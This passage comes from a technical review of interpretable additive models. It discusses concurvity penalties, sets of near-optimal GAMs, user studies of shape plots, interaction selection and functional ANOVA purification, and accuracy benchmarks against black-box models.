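where R is the average, over all pairs of features, of the absolute correlation between their two curves:

R = [2 / (p(p − 1))] Σi<j |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|

Here p is the number of features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The correlation is between the curves' values for the people in the data, not between the raw features. If no two curves are correlated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, so curves that are not flat cannot cancel each other out.

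The cancelling is easiest to see in time-series forecasts. NeuralProphet, a forecasting model, can add a daily pattern to a weekly one. Any pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a flexible weekly curve can contain a daily pattern that the daily curve cancels. In a test by Siems and colleagues, a flexible version fitted the data well, but both components contained rapid oscillations that largely cancelled each other. With the penalty, the fit was about as good, and the daily and weekly patterns were clearly separate.

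The penalty reduced accuracy more on real tabular data. Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on Californian house prices from 60 random starts. Without the penalty, a district's number of households and its population made large contributions that mostly cancelled each other. The penalty reduced both to nearly nothing, but hardly changed the curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features. In their tests of different penalty strengths, R fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 while the validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. They say that this does not significantly compromise the fit, but an increase in error of more than a tenth would matter in many applications.

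The penalty also tends to make the model rely on one correlated feature over another, and which one can be arbitrary. When Siems and colleagues trained a model on two identical features, the penalised version used one or the other depending on the random start. For the same reason, the importance of longitude and latitude in the Californian data fell into two clusters across training runs. A reader who sees only one run may therefore find a nearly flat curve for latitude without knowing that another run would have flattened longitude. Locating a house takes both coordinates, so suppressing one may explain some of the lost accuracy.

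A low correlation between the curves is also not evidence that they are true. In the complete set of eight houses, size and location have a correlation of 0.5. Each has only two values, so the curves have the same correlation whatever their heights, unless one of them is flat. The penalty therefore either changes nothing or removes a real effect of size or location.

Zhang and colleagues raise a further objection, that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They use the function

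f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2

where x1 and x2 follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. As they increased λ, the curves of the trained models became less correlated but remained related in a nonlinear way. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so a curve and its absolute value can have a correlation of zero although the first determines the second. Siems and colleagues saw something similar in their own V-shaped example. The penalty brought the correlation between the two curves from 0.92 to −0.03, but the second curve's heights were still roughly the absolute value of the first's.

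The minimum in this function is an interaction, so no additive model can fit it exactly, which makes the example a somewhat unfair test of the penalty. But it also shows what the penalty does to a good approximation. Because min(x1, x2) equals half of x1 + x2 − |x1 − x2|, the best additive approximation is close to 0.4x1 + 0.4x2 plus a constant. Its two curves are nearly straight lines with a correlation of about 0.9, so the penalty discourages them. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. That penalty would still discourage these two lines, since they depend on each other as strongly as x1 and x2 do.

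### Sets of nearly equally good models

An analyst can look at all the sets of curves that fit about equally well, instead of having the algorithm choose one. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate it for GAMs whose curves are step functions.

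Their method starts by fixing where the steps are. A model is then just a list of step heights, or a single point in a space with one dimension per height. The good models are the points whose loss, a combination of prediction error and penalties for complexity, stays below a chosen limit. In most of their experiments the limit is 1% above the lowest loss. These points form a region without holes or dents, and Zhong and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside it:

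(ω − ωc)ᵀ Q (ω − ωc) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of heights, ωc is the centre of the ellipsoid and the matrix Q determines its shape. A long axis is a direction in which the curves can change a lot with little loss of fit. For the six houses, where size and location are indistinguishable, moving along the long axis would make one curve steeper and the other flatter by the same amount.

The ellipsoid can be used to calculate the smallest and largest importance a feature has in any good model. Zhong and colleagues measure importance by the average absolute height of a curve, weighted by the number of people at each step. In diabetes data, they conclude that blood glucose is the most important feature in all the good models and remains important even in the model that uses it least. This is a stronger result than high importance in one model, because splitting the effect differently between correlated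 features cannot overturn it.

Researchers can also check whether a jump appears in most of the good models. Zhong and colleagues found a sudden dip near 330 in the curve for the PF ratio, the measure of lung function in intensive care patients. They drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and 7,012 had a downward jump there, while some of the others had an upward one. The step contains only about one patient in 8,000, so its height has almost no effect on the loss.

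This finding may be compatible with Chang and colleagues' explanation of the drop at 332, which is that a large group of low-risk patients had the average filled in for a missing measurement. The step has too few patients to contain that group, but it is probably a narrow step next to the filled-in value. The 70% is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not the probability that the jump is real, and it would change with the limit on the loss.

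Users can also request changes. In the diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumps near 60. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a curve without the jump, no model in the set had one, so the algorithm returned the closest model in the set, which still had a small jump. They contrast this with the editing tool described earlier, which does not guarantee that an edited model still performs well.

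For the asthma curve, however, this guarantee would be a disadvantage. The physician wants a model that fits the hospital records less well, because the records reflect treatment that the new decisions would change. Moving the edited curve back into the set of good models could restore part of the protective effect. All the models in such a set are fitted to the same records, so they would probably all show asthma lowering the risk. That consistency would not be evidence about what happens to untreated patients.

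Zhang and colleagues think giving experts a set of models is currently the best compromise. In their view, one model with stable curves may be enough for automating a decision, but someone who wants to understand the data should see the alternatives. The number of alternatives makes this difficult in practice. The ellipsoid covers only one choice of step positions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a person could make sense of the many others.

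### How people read the plots

These methods help only if readers question the curves. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use GAM plots and SHAP plots. Two of the coauthors, Nori and Caruana, helped develop the GAM software in the study.

Kaur and colleagues first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company, six using GAM plots and five using SHAP. The participants examined a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the plots. Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about it. One GAM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

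The data also contained education twice, once as a category and once as a number, and three of the 11 participants noticed. This duplication is perfect concurvity, so either feature can take over the other's effect and each can look less important than education really is.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident and reported less mental effort, which supports the claim that additive models are easier to read. But computing SHAP values for the GAM took too long, so the two groups used different models. The survey therefore compared two software packages as much as two kinds of plot.

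Most participants didn't know what the vertical axis measured. For the plots of single features, 1.9% described it accurately, another 7.5% gave a correct but incomplete description, and 43% only repeated the label. The remaining 47.6% did not understand it, and many of them mistook the score for the model's prediction or the recorded outcome. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users, so the share who understood the axis could be higher for GAM plots alone. A reader who mistakes the score for a probability will misjudge the size of every effect in a classifier.

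Kaur and colleagues also gave manipulated charts to about half of the survey participants, which labeled the least important features with the names of the most important ones. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did, and few voiced suspicions. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One SHAP user approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Someone could just as easily make up a reason why asthma protects people from pneumonia. Participants with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

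The shape of a curve also affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that 144 plots required. The plots came from three kinds of GAM trained on 20 real datasets, with all labels and context removed. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings. The percentage is this high partly because averaging at least 12 ratings per plot removes most of the disagreement between people. The study also excluded 26 volunteers who made mistakes in a short test of graph reading, so an untrained reader might find the plots harder.

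These ratings measure effort rather than understanding. A smooth curve is easier to read even if the smoothing has removed a real drop, as splines did with the PF ratio. An analyst who chose the curves with the fewest peaks would often choose splines, whose worst-case fidelity was the lowest of the four methods compared earlier.

A more recent study, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, tested whether people can use the plots to answer questions. It gave 25 people plots that show separate curves for a feature under different conditions on the other features. They answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions about an artificial model correctly. On the bicycle rental data they did better with these plots than with those of a GA2M, as did the 13 participants who considered themselves advanced or expert. However, the questions about the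 conditional plots always came first and included the warm-up, so participants had practised only with the conditional plots.

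## What happens to the curves when features interact?

The pneumonia model with the misleading asthma curve has pair terms as well as curves. Pair terms let a model represent effects that no GAM can, such as age having a stronger effect on smokers, and they often make predictions more accurate. The plots and the constant still add up to the score, so completeness holds. But separability fails for every feature with an interaction, and the same model can have several sets of curves that seem to contradict each other.

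### What counts as an interaction

Two features interact if the effect of changing one of them on the score depends on the value of the other. With two binary features, the four possible scores are enough to check this:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

Raising x2 from 0 to 1 changes the score by f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) when x1 is 1 and by f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) when x1 is 0. The expression is the difference between these two changes. If it is zero, the features don't interact. Otherwise, no sum of a curve over x1 and a curve over x2 can produce the four scores.

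*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers larger groups. A group of k features has an interaction of order k if the score cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those features. The function x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 has three interactions of order two and none of order three, because each product leaves out a feature.

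The product x1x2x3 has a third-order interaction. Suppose each feature is −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. The average output is then zero for every value of any one feature and for every combination of values of any two. Plots of these averages for single features and pairs would all be flat, even though the three features together determine the output.

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the score. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x1²x3) + x2x3. Here x1 and x3 appear in a product but don't interact, because the logarithm turns the product into the sum 2 log(x1) + log(x3). Only x2 and x3 interact. For the same reason, a classifier without interactions in log-odds usually has interactions in probability.

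### What pair terms do to the plots

Lou and colleagues, who introduced GA2Ms, add the selected pair terms to the curves:

g(E[y | x]) = β0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

GA2Ms stop at pairs because a heatmap can still show a function of two features. Thirty features give 30 curves, 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pair surfaces, and 4,060 groups of three. If every feature has ten possible values, the curves have 300 heights in total and the pair surfaces have 43,500. Hardly anyone would read 435 heatmaps, and in a small dataset many of the cells would contain mostly noise, so a GA2M includes only some of the pairs.

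Even a few pair terms change how to read a curve. If feature i changes from a to b, the score changes by

fi(b) − fi(a) + Σj [fij(b, xj) − fij(a, xj)]

where the sum covers the pair terms that contain feature i. If age appears in three pair terms, a reader needs its curve, three heatmaps and the patient's values for three other features to work out what ten more years add to the score.

Interactions also make the model harder to edit. Setting both points of an asthma curve to zero removes asthma from the model only if no pair term contains it.

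The curve can even slope in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues describe their function min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2 as two individual effects that slope downwards and an interaction that rises. A small increase in x1 raises the score by 0.9 times that increase if x1 is below x2, and lowers it by 0.1 times that increase if x1 is above x2. Someone who looked only at the two curves would conclude that raising x1 lowers the score in both cases.

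### How algorithms choose the pairs

Lou and colleagues' selection method, FAST, starts from a fitted additive model. It looks for pairs that can explain the model's residuals:

1. For a pair of features, divide each feature's range at one point, which splits the data into four groups.
2. Predict the average residual in each group and measure the remaining squared error.
3. Try all combinations of the two division points and keep the one with the lowest error. The lower this error, the stronger the apparent interaction.
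4. Repeat this for every pair, rank the pairs and select the highest.

The model then keeps the curves fixed and fits the selected pair terms to the residuals. FAST uses cumulative tables of the residuals to evaluate each new division without rereading the data. In a test with ten features and 10,000 records, it took about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the additive model. A method that compares models with and without each interaction took almost a week.

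FAST ranked 10 of the 11 true pairs in that test at the top. It placed the last one below a false pair, but heatmaps of the residuals showed that the two were about equally strong. Larger searches are harder, and with 100 features (4,950 pairs), FAST needed about a million records to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means that all true pairs rank above all false ones.

Correlated features can produce false pairs, which seem to interact but don't. If x1 and x2 interact and x6 closely follows x1, then x6 and x2 also seem to interact. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95 and found that the false pair's importance shrank during fitting once the model also contained the true pair. This correction works only if the true pair is selected.

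GAMI-Net, a neural model that Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto published in 2021, considers an interaction between two features only if at least one of them already has an important curve. This heredity rule shortens the search, but it excludes pairs whose features matter only in combination. For example, if the output is x1x2 and the two features independently take the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, both curves are flat, so the rule would exclude the pair that determines the output.

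NODE-GAM consists of soft decision trees, which can be trained by gradient descent. Its version with pair terms limits each tree to two features and learns which two to use, so it selects pairs while fitting them. Sparse interaction additive networks use a separately trained neural network to detect interactions, and can include groups of more than two features. According to Zhang and colleagues, sparse interaction additive networks approximate that network's second derivatives with finite differences, which is essentially the four-score comparison above applied at many points.

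Jia and colleagues' TabDistill uses a tabular foundation model to select interactions. One such model is TabPFN, which was trained on many artificial tables and makes predictions for a new table without further training. TabDistill gives the model the dataset, then analyzes its predictions one record at a time with an explanation method called SPEX. SPEX hides different subsets of the record's features, measures how the prediction changes and searches for a few interactions that account for the changes. TabDistill then passes the interactions that appear most often across the records to an EBM.

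The tests covered 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten features. Jia and colleagues ranked nine methods by the accuracy of the resulting EBM. When each method could add only one interaction to a regression model, TabDistill's average rank was 1.82 and FAST's was 3.56. With eight interactions, the average ranks were 4.23 and 4.91.

These results are limited evidence for TabDistill, because seven of the nine methods are versions of it and ranks don't show how much the accuracy improved. TabDistill could also select groups of three features, whereas FAST could select only pairs, so part of TabDistill's advantage may come from more flexible terms rather than from better choices. On AUC, FAST had the better average rank with five and with six interactions.

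For anyone who wants to interpret the selected pairs, their instability matters more. On a set of regression tasks, Jia and colleagues reduced the number of samples used for selection from 500 to 400. On average, 75% of the eight selected interactions stayed the same for TabDistill and 60% for FAST. The selections may still predict about equally well, but a reader who treats the list of pairs as a discovery about the data would often get a different list from slightly fewer samples.

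Jia and colleagues also give an example with a larger group of features, using data on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars. TabDistill selected longitude, latitude and model type together because the geographic pattern of prices differed between sport models and the others. A reader can view this term as one map per model type, but a single heatmap would not be enough for a term with three continuous features.

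### One function, several sets of curves

Even if an algorithm selects the right pair of features and the model predicts perfectly, its curves can take almost any shape. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives an absurd example in which one term includes the number of shoes the reader owns. The total is still correct because the term containing all features offsets any errors in the other terms.

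This can happen with much more plausible curves. Take a function of two binary features that is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. All three versions in this table compute it exactly:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each curve, feature off | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Each curve, feature on | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Pair term, both off | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Pair term, one on | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
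| Pair term, both on | 1 | −1 | +0.25 |

In version A, both curves are flat, and a reader would conclude that neither feature matters on its own. In version B, each feature adds one point, and the pair term subtracts one point if at least one feature is on, as if the features had overlapping effects. Centring every term doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the curves in version A would stay flat.

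Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that the regression formula with a product term has the same problem. The formula x1 + x2 + x1x2 seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which seems to have only an interaction. The coefficients depend on where the analyst places each feature's zero point, even though the predictions don't.

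### Functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, removes this freedom by requiring every term to average zero over each of its own features. For a pair term, the condition is

Σ w(xi, xj) fij(xi, xj) = 0

where the sum runs over all values of xi for each fixed xj, and over all values of xj for each fixed xi. The weight w is the share of the population with that combination of values. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. Versions of the decomposition for independent features are much older, but Hooker developed this weighted form in 2007 for features that depend on each other.

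Version A violates the condition. If the features are balanced and independent, its pair term averages 0.5 over the second feature when the first is on. This 0.5 doesn't depend on the second feature, so it belongs in the first feature's curve. Once all such amounts are in the curves, the pair term is uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone. It then contains only what no sum of curves could represent, which Lengerich and colleagues call a pure interaction effect. For Zhang and colleagues' function with the minimum, the decomposition would produce two rising curves with slopes close to 0.4.

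Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm computes the decomposition for models whose terms are step functions, such as EBMs. It works on a trained model and treats each pair term as a table:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row. Subtract it from every cell in the row and add it to the corresponding height on the row feature's curve.
2. Do the same for each column, using the column feature's curve.
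3. Check the rows again, because changing the columns may have given them non-zero averages. Repeat until all row and column averages are zero.
4. Centre each curve and add its average to the constant.

If the model has terms for larger groups of features, the algorithm starts with those terms and moves their averages down one order at a time. Each subtraction has a matching addition, so the predictions never change.

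For version A with balanced, independent features, the row averages in the first step are 0 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the second row changes its cells from 0 and 1 to −0.5 and +0.5. The columns then average −0.25 and +0.25, and subtracting these averages leaves each of the four cells at either −0.25 or +0.25. The first curve has heights of 0 and 0.5, so centring it adds 0.25 to the constant and produces version C. Starting from version B gives the same result.

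In version C, the two curves and the pair term each have a variance of 0.25², or 0.0625. With independent features, these variances add up to the function's total variance of 0.1875, so the interaction accounts for one third of it.

### The weighting changes the explanation

Now suppose that both features are on for 40% of people, both are off for 40%, and each mismatch accounts for 10%. The function is still 1 only if both features are on. Starting again from version A, the first row average is 0.8, because 80% of people with the first feature on also have the second one on. After one pass, the difference between on and off is 0.8 on the first curve and 0.32 on the second. The differences are 0.61 and 0.44 after two passes and 0.54 and 0.48 after three, and both approach 0.5. As with backfitting, the first feature starts with part of the second feature's effect.

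Lengerich and colleagues prove that a single pass is enough with uniform weights. For other weights, they state that each sweep over the rows or columns at least halves the amount left to move. In this example, each sweep after the first leaves 60% of that amount, and the correlation between the features is also 0.6. The stated rate therefore seems too fast for strongly correlated features, although the algorithm still converges to the correct tables here.

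| | Features agree 20% of the time | Features agree 50% of the time | Features agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Each main effect | ±0.25 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| Interaction, features agree | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Interaction, features differ | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Interaction's share of variance | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The three columns describe the same function and differ only in the population. The interaction accounts for 44% of the variance in the first population but 17% in the last, so its importance depends on which population is meant. In general, if the features agree with probability p, the interaction's share of the variance is (1 − p)/(2 − p). This falls to zero as p approaches 1, because the features then almost never differ and a sum of two curves describes nearly everyone.

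The main effects stay the same in this symmetrical example, but they differ from group averages. When the features agree 80% of the time, people with the first feature on have an average output of 0.8, which is 0.4 above the constant. The main effect accounts for only 0.25 of that difference, and the rest comes from the second feature, which is usually on as well.

*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that the decomposition is unique once the analyst assigns a single distribution to the features, but that analysts in environmental and climate science often can't justify using only one. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the right choice and compare three estimates of it. One weights all combinations of feature values equally, another weights them by their frequency in the training data, and the third mixes the two. Equal weights can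 let impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, influence the curves. Observed frequencies are noisy for rare combinations and give no weight to combinations missing from the data.

A reader may also need a distribution other than the true one. For example, a hospital that uses a model on its own patients would presumably want main effects for those patients, and could get them by purifying the same model again with different weights.

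Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two levels of splits on California house prices. Before purification, the heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive houses in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which they attribute to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas on the unpurified term. On the COMPAS data, purification made the main effects of such trees much more consistent with those of other models, but the strength of the effects depended on the weighting.

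A GA2M should need less purification because it fits its curves before its pair terms. In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve. But it significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appears in many pair terms, and the shape of that curve near a value of 50 depended on the weighting. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification can't create noise in the model, so the noise must already have been in the pair terms, where it was harder to see.

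### When the data do not determine the interaction

Purification finds a unique way to describe a given model's predictions, but it can't determine whether another model with different interactions would fit the same data equally well. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) examines this question for neural networks that forecast time series.

Their model predicts one variable from the recent values of others, called sources. It adds up one contribution per source, like a neural additive model, but other variables can multiply each contribution:

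forecast = constant + Σj fj(xj) × Πk gjk(xk)

Each xj stands for the last few values of variable j. The gates gjk are positive functions, and the variables that control them are called modulators. For example, nitrogen dioxide contributes to the ozone forecast, and a gate that depends on temperature makes this contribution larger or smaller. A reader would probably interpret such a gate as a discovery about atmospheric chemistry.

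Kuskova and colleagues show why a fitted model can identify the wrong modulator. Suppose two candidate modulators always have the same value x, and their gates are proportional to e^(ax) and e^(bx). The product is proportional to e^((a+b)x), so the data determine only the sum of a and b. The modulator is the first variable if a = 1 and b = 0, but the second if a = 0 and b = 1. These two models make identical forecasts on the observed data, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Their forecasts differ only when the two variables take different values.

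Their main theorem gives conditions under which the interactions are identifiable, meaning that two models with the same forecasts must have the same modulators, gates and contributions. Each gate must average 1, since otherwise one could double a gate and halve the contribution it multiplies without changing the forecast. Every listed modulator must have some effect. The functions must be continuous, and one source's contribution must not be reproducible from those of other sources. The data must cover all combinations of the relevant variables' values within a connected region.

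Kuskova and colleagues prove that contributions don't imitate each other, but only under strong conditions. The simplest case requires independent sources and no variable that appears in two contributions. They use the functional ANOVA to extend the result to modulators shared by several sources, but under further assumptions, including that no source acts as a modulator for another. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that training on a finite dataset will find the identifiable answer.

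For practical use, Kuskova and colleagues propose a check before training and another one afterwards. The first is the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the candidate variables vary in. It is computed from the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along uncorrelated directions:

effective rank = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

For two variables with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, this equals 2/(1 + ρ²). It is 2 if they are uncorrelated, 1.47 at a correlation of 0.6, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. A low value suggests that the data can't separate the modulators. They may still be inseparable when the value is high, because the covariance matrix doesn't detect nonlinear relationships. The second check is therefore to train the model twice from different random starts and compare the modulators. A difference between them is evidence against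 the discovery, but two runs can also produce the same wrong answer.

In simulations with two known modulators, the model failed to identify both in all five attempts with 1,000 time steps, but succeeded in every attempt with 25,000. When Kuskova and colleagues made the modulators increasingly correlated, the effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, all ten attempts failed. A GA2M-type model found the true interactions in all 15 runs, while the gated model found them in 12 of 15. The gates were therefore no better than the GA2M-type model at finding interactions in these tests, and their main advantage is that the theorem applies to them.

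The real data gave mixed results:

| Data | Effective rank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, nitrogen dioxide and ozone | 4.04 to 4.12 | Temperature was the strongest modulator at all four sites |
| Beijing, fine and coarse particles | below 3.02 | Wind speed, the expected modulator, never came first |
| Economic growth and resource rents | reported as 4.47 of 4 | Two training runs chose different modulators |
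| Stock market volatility | 1.49 to 1.97 | Two training runs agreed 44% of the time |

The ozone result is convincing because it matches known chemistry and appeared at four separate sites. The particle result is harder to interpret. Dew point ranked first at three of the four sites, which is fairly consistent for data that supposedly can't identify a modulator. Wind speed may simply have been the wrong hypothesis. The effective rank reported for economic growth can't be right because it exceeds the maximum possible value. That maximum grows with the number of variables and past values, so 4 is not a general threshold for safe interpretation.

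The stock market models show why a single training run can be misleading. Retraining the model often changed which modulator was strongest, even though the strongest modulator in each run beat the next one by a factor of 1.9 to 5.8.

Correlated data can even leave the order of an interaction undetermined. Kuskova and colleagues give the example of x1x2x3, a three-way interaction. If x3 always equals x1 in the data, the function equals x1²x2, and a single heatmap over x1 and x2 can show the whole function.

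## How much accuracy does an additive model give up?

Adding pair terms or giving up the additive form altogether makes a model harder to read, so either is worthwhile only if it improves predictions. Random forests, boosted trees with several splits and deep neural networks can combine any number of features, and researchers call them black-box or full-complexity models. To measure the accuracy lost by using an additive model, researchers train an additive model and a full-complexity model on the same data and compare their errors on new records.

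### Early comparisons

In 2012, Lou and colleagues compared spline and tree-based GAMs, using linear and logistic regression as the lower limit on accuracy and random forests as the upper limit (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?*, 2022). *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) reports that the combination of bagging and boosting that EBMs still use performed well. But random forests are not a real upper limit, since even a GAM without pair terms had a higher AUC on the pneumonia records described earlier.

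On ten classification datasets, Chang and colleagues also tested two full-complexity models, a random forest and an XGBoost model whose trees could combine up to three features. This XGBoost model, the EBM and the greedy EBM had the best average results.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their NAMs with other models on two classification and two regression tasks. For regression, they report the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower values are better.

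| Model | Intensive care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

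(The paper describes its AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, a different measure from the one used so far. A logistic regression would hardly reach 0.975 on that measure for an event as rare as fraud, so these are probably ordinary AUCs.)

On card fraud, all the models except the single tree are practically tied. On intensive care deaths, XGBoost leads the NAM by 0.014, about twice the standard deviation across the five test folds. The gaps are larger on the regression tasks, where the NAM's RMSE is 5% higher than the deep network's for credit scores and 14% higher for house prices. Even so, the NAM closes 84% of the gap between linear regression and the best model for credit scores, and 70% for house prices.

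The gap for house prices is probably due to location, because a GAM has separate curves for latitude and longitude.

### Why the gap is large for some tasks

Even a perfect model has some error, because outcomes contain noise. With unlimited data, the best possible model has a mean squared error equal to the noise variance. The best additive model also misses the part of the true function that no sum of curves can represent, which is the interaction part of the functional ANOVA. The ratio of their errors is therefore

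RMSE of best additive model / RMSE of best model = √(1 + interaction variance / noise variance)

The earlier function, which is 1 if two balanced, independent features are both on and 0 otherwise, has an interaction variance of 0.0625. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best additive model has an RMSE of 0.56, which is 12% higher than the true function's 0.50. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the RMSE is 0.27 instead of 0.10. The interaction is the same in both cases, but it increases the RMSE by a smaller percentage when the noise is larger. Correlation between features can also shrink the gap. If the two features agree for 80% of people, the interaction variance falls to 0.04.

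Yes-or-no outcomes are very noisy unless the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 15% risk of dying and half have a 25% risk, and only an interaction distinguishes them. An additive model predicts 20% for everyone. Its mean squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.1575 for a model that predicts the true risks, a difference of 1.6%. This may be why classification benchmarks often show such small gaps. A small gap can still matter, since the additive model's prediction is off by five percentage points for every patient.

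On a small dataset, an additive model may predict better than the full-complexity model even if the true function contains interactions. The full-complexity model has to estimate those interactions and can fit noise instead, which can add more error than leaving them out.

The accuracy an additive model gives up also depends on the kind of data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that the columns of a table have no spatial or sequential structure to exploit, which helps models that treat each feature separately. In a photograph, by contrast, a single pixel carries little information without its neighbours. The paper predicts that GAMs will lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate but remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones.

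### What an average hides

Zschech and colleagues compared five additive models with six others on 12 datasets, seven for classification and five for regression. They left most settings at their defaults but gave the EBM ten pair terms. These are their RMSEs for the regression tasks, together with the average of each column:

| Task | Records | Linear regression | Splines | EBM with ten pairs | XGBoost |
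|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 205 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Student grades | 649 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.800 |
| Violent crimes | 1,994 | 0.312 | 0.503 | 0.311 | 0.343 |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 0.499 | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| House prices | 20,640 | 0.352 | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| Average | | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.273 | 0.289 |

Averaged over the five tasks, the EBM has lower error than XGBoost. It does better on the three small datasets, where even linear regression beats XGBoost. On the two large ones, its error is higher than XGBoost's, by 46% for bike rentals and 11% for house prices. The average is therefore misleading for someone with 20,000 records.

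The spline model's error on bike rentals is more than four times XGBoost's, probably because it has no pair terms to capture the interaction between hour and type of day described earlier. A single decision tree also does much better than the splines, with an error of 0.080. The EBM with ten pairs removes about 94% of the splines' excess squared error over XGBoost, though some of this improvement may come from its step-shaped curves rather than its pair terms.

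Zschech and colleagues call the differences between the best additive and black-box models marginally small. They put the largest difference for regression at 0.019, which is the EBM's deficit on bike rentals. That is small compared with the errors on student grades but almost half of XGBoost's error on bike rentals. Their comparison also picks the best additive model for each dataset after seeing the test results, whereas an analyst has to choose one in advance.

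ExNN, one of the five models, isn't additive in the original features either, because it first mixes all the features into new combinations and then fits a curve to each combination. Zschech and colleagues consider its plots hardly interpretable when many features are involved, yet it has the best result of the additive models on airline passenger satisfaction, the largest dataset. They are compared by F1-score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. On this dataset ExNN scores 0.951, the EBM 0.945 and XGBoost 0.963. Averaged over all seven classification tasks, the EBM scores 0.827 and XGBoost 0.828, so this gap nearly disappears too.

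The NAM performed worst on most of the datasets, with an RMSE above 1 on all five regression tasks. Zschech and colleagues attribute this to strong overfitting under the default settings. On bike rentals, its error was more than twice that of linear regression. Overfitting doesn't seem to fully explain such a large error on a dataset with 12 features and over 17,000 records, so the training may have failed in some other way. These poor results aren't evidence against the additive form, because Agarwal and colleagues' tuned NAMs were about as accurate as EBMs. But NAMs are slow to tune, since training on the bike data took an average of 557 seconds per fold, compared with 4 seconds for the EBM and 0.15 for XGBoost.

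### Comparisons with more tuning and more data

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, addresses the tuning problem. They compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their extensive search for good settings, with cross-validation, took 68,500 model runs, about 245 for each combination of model and dataset. They conclude there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

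A strict trade-off between interpretability and accuracy would mean that a more interpretable model always predicts less accurately. A few datasets on which a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute that, though a GAM could still be much less accurate on a particular task. The result is a reason to test GAMs before rejecting them.

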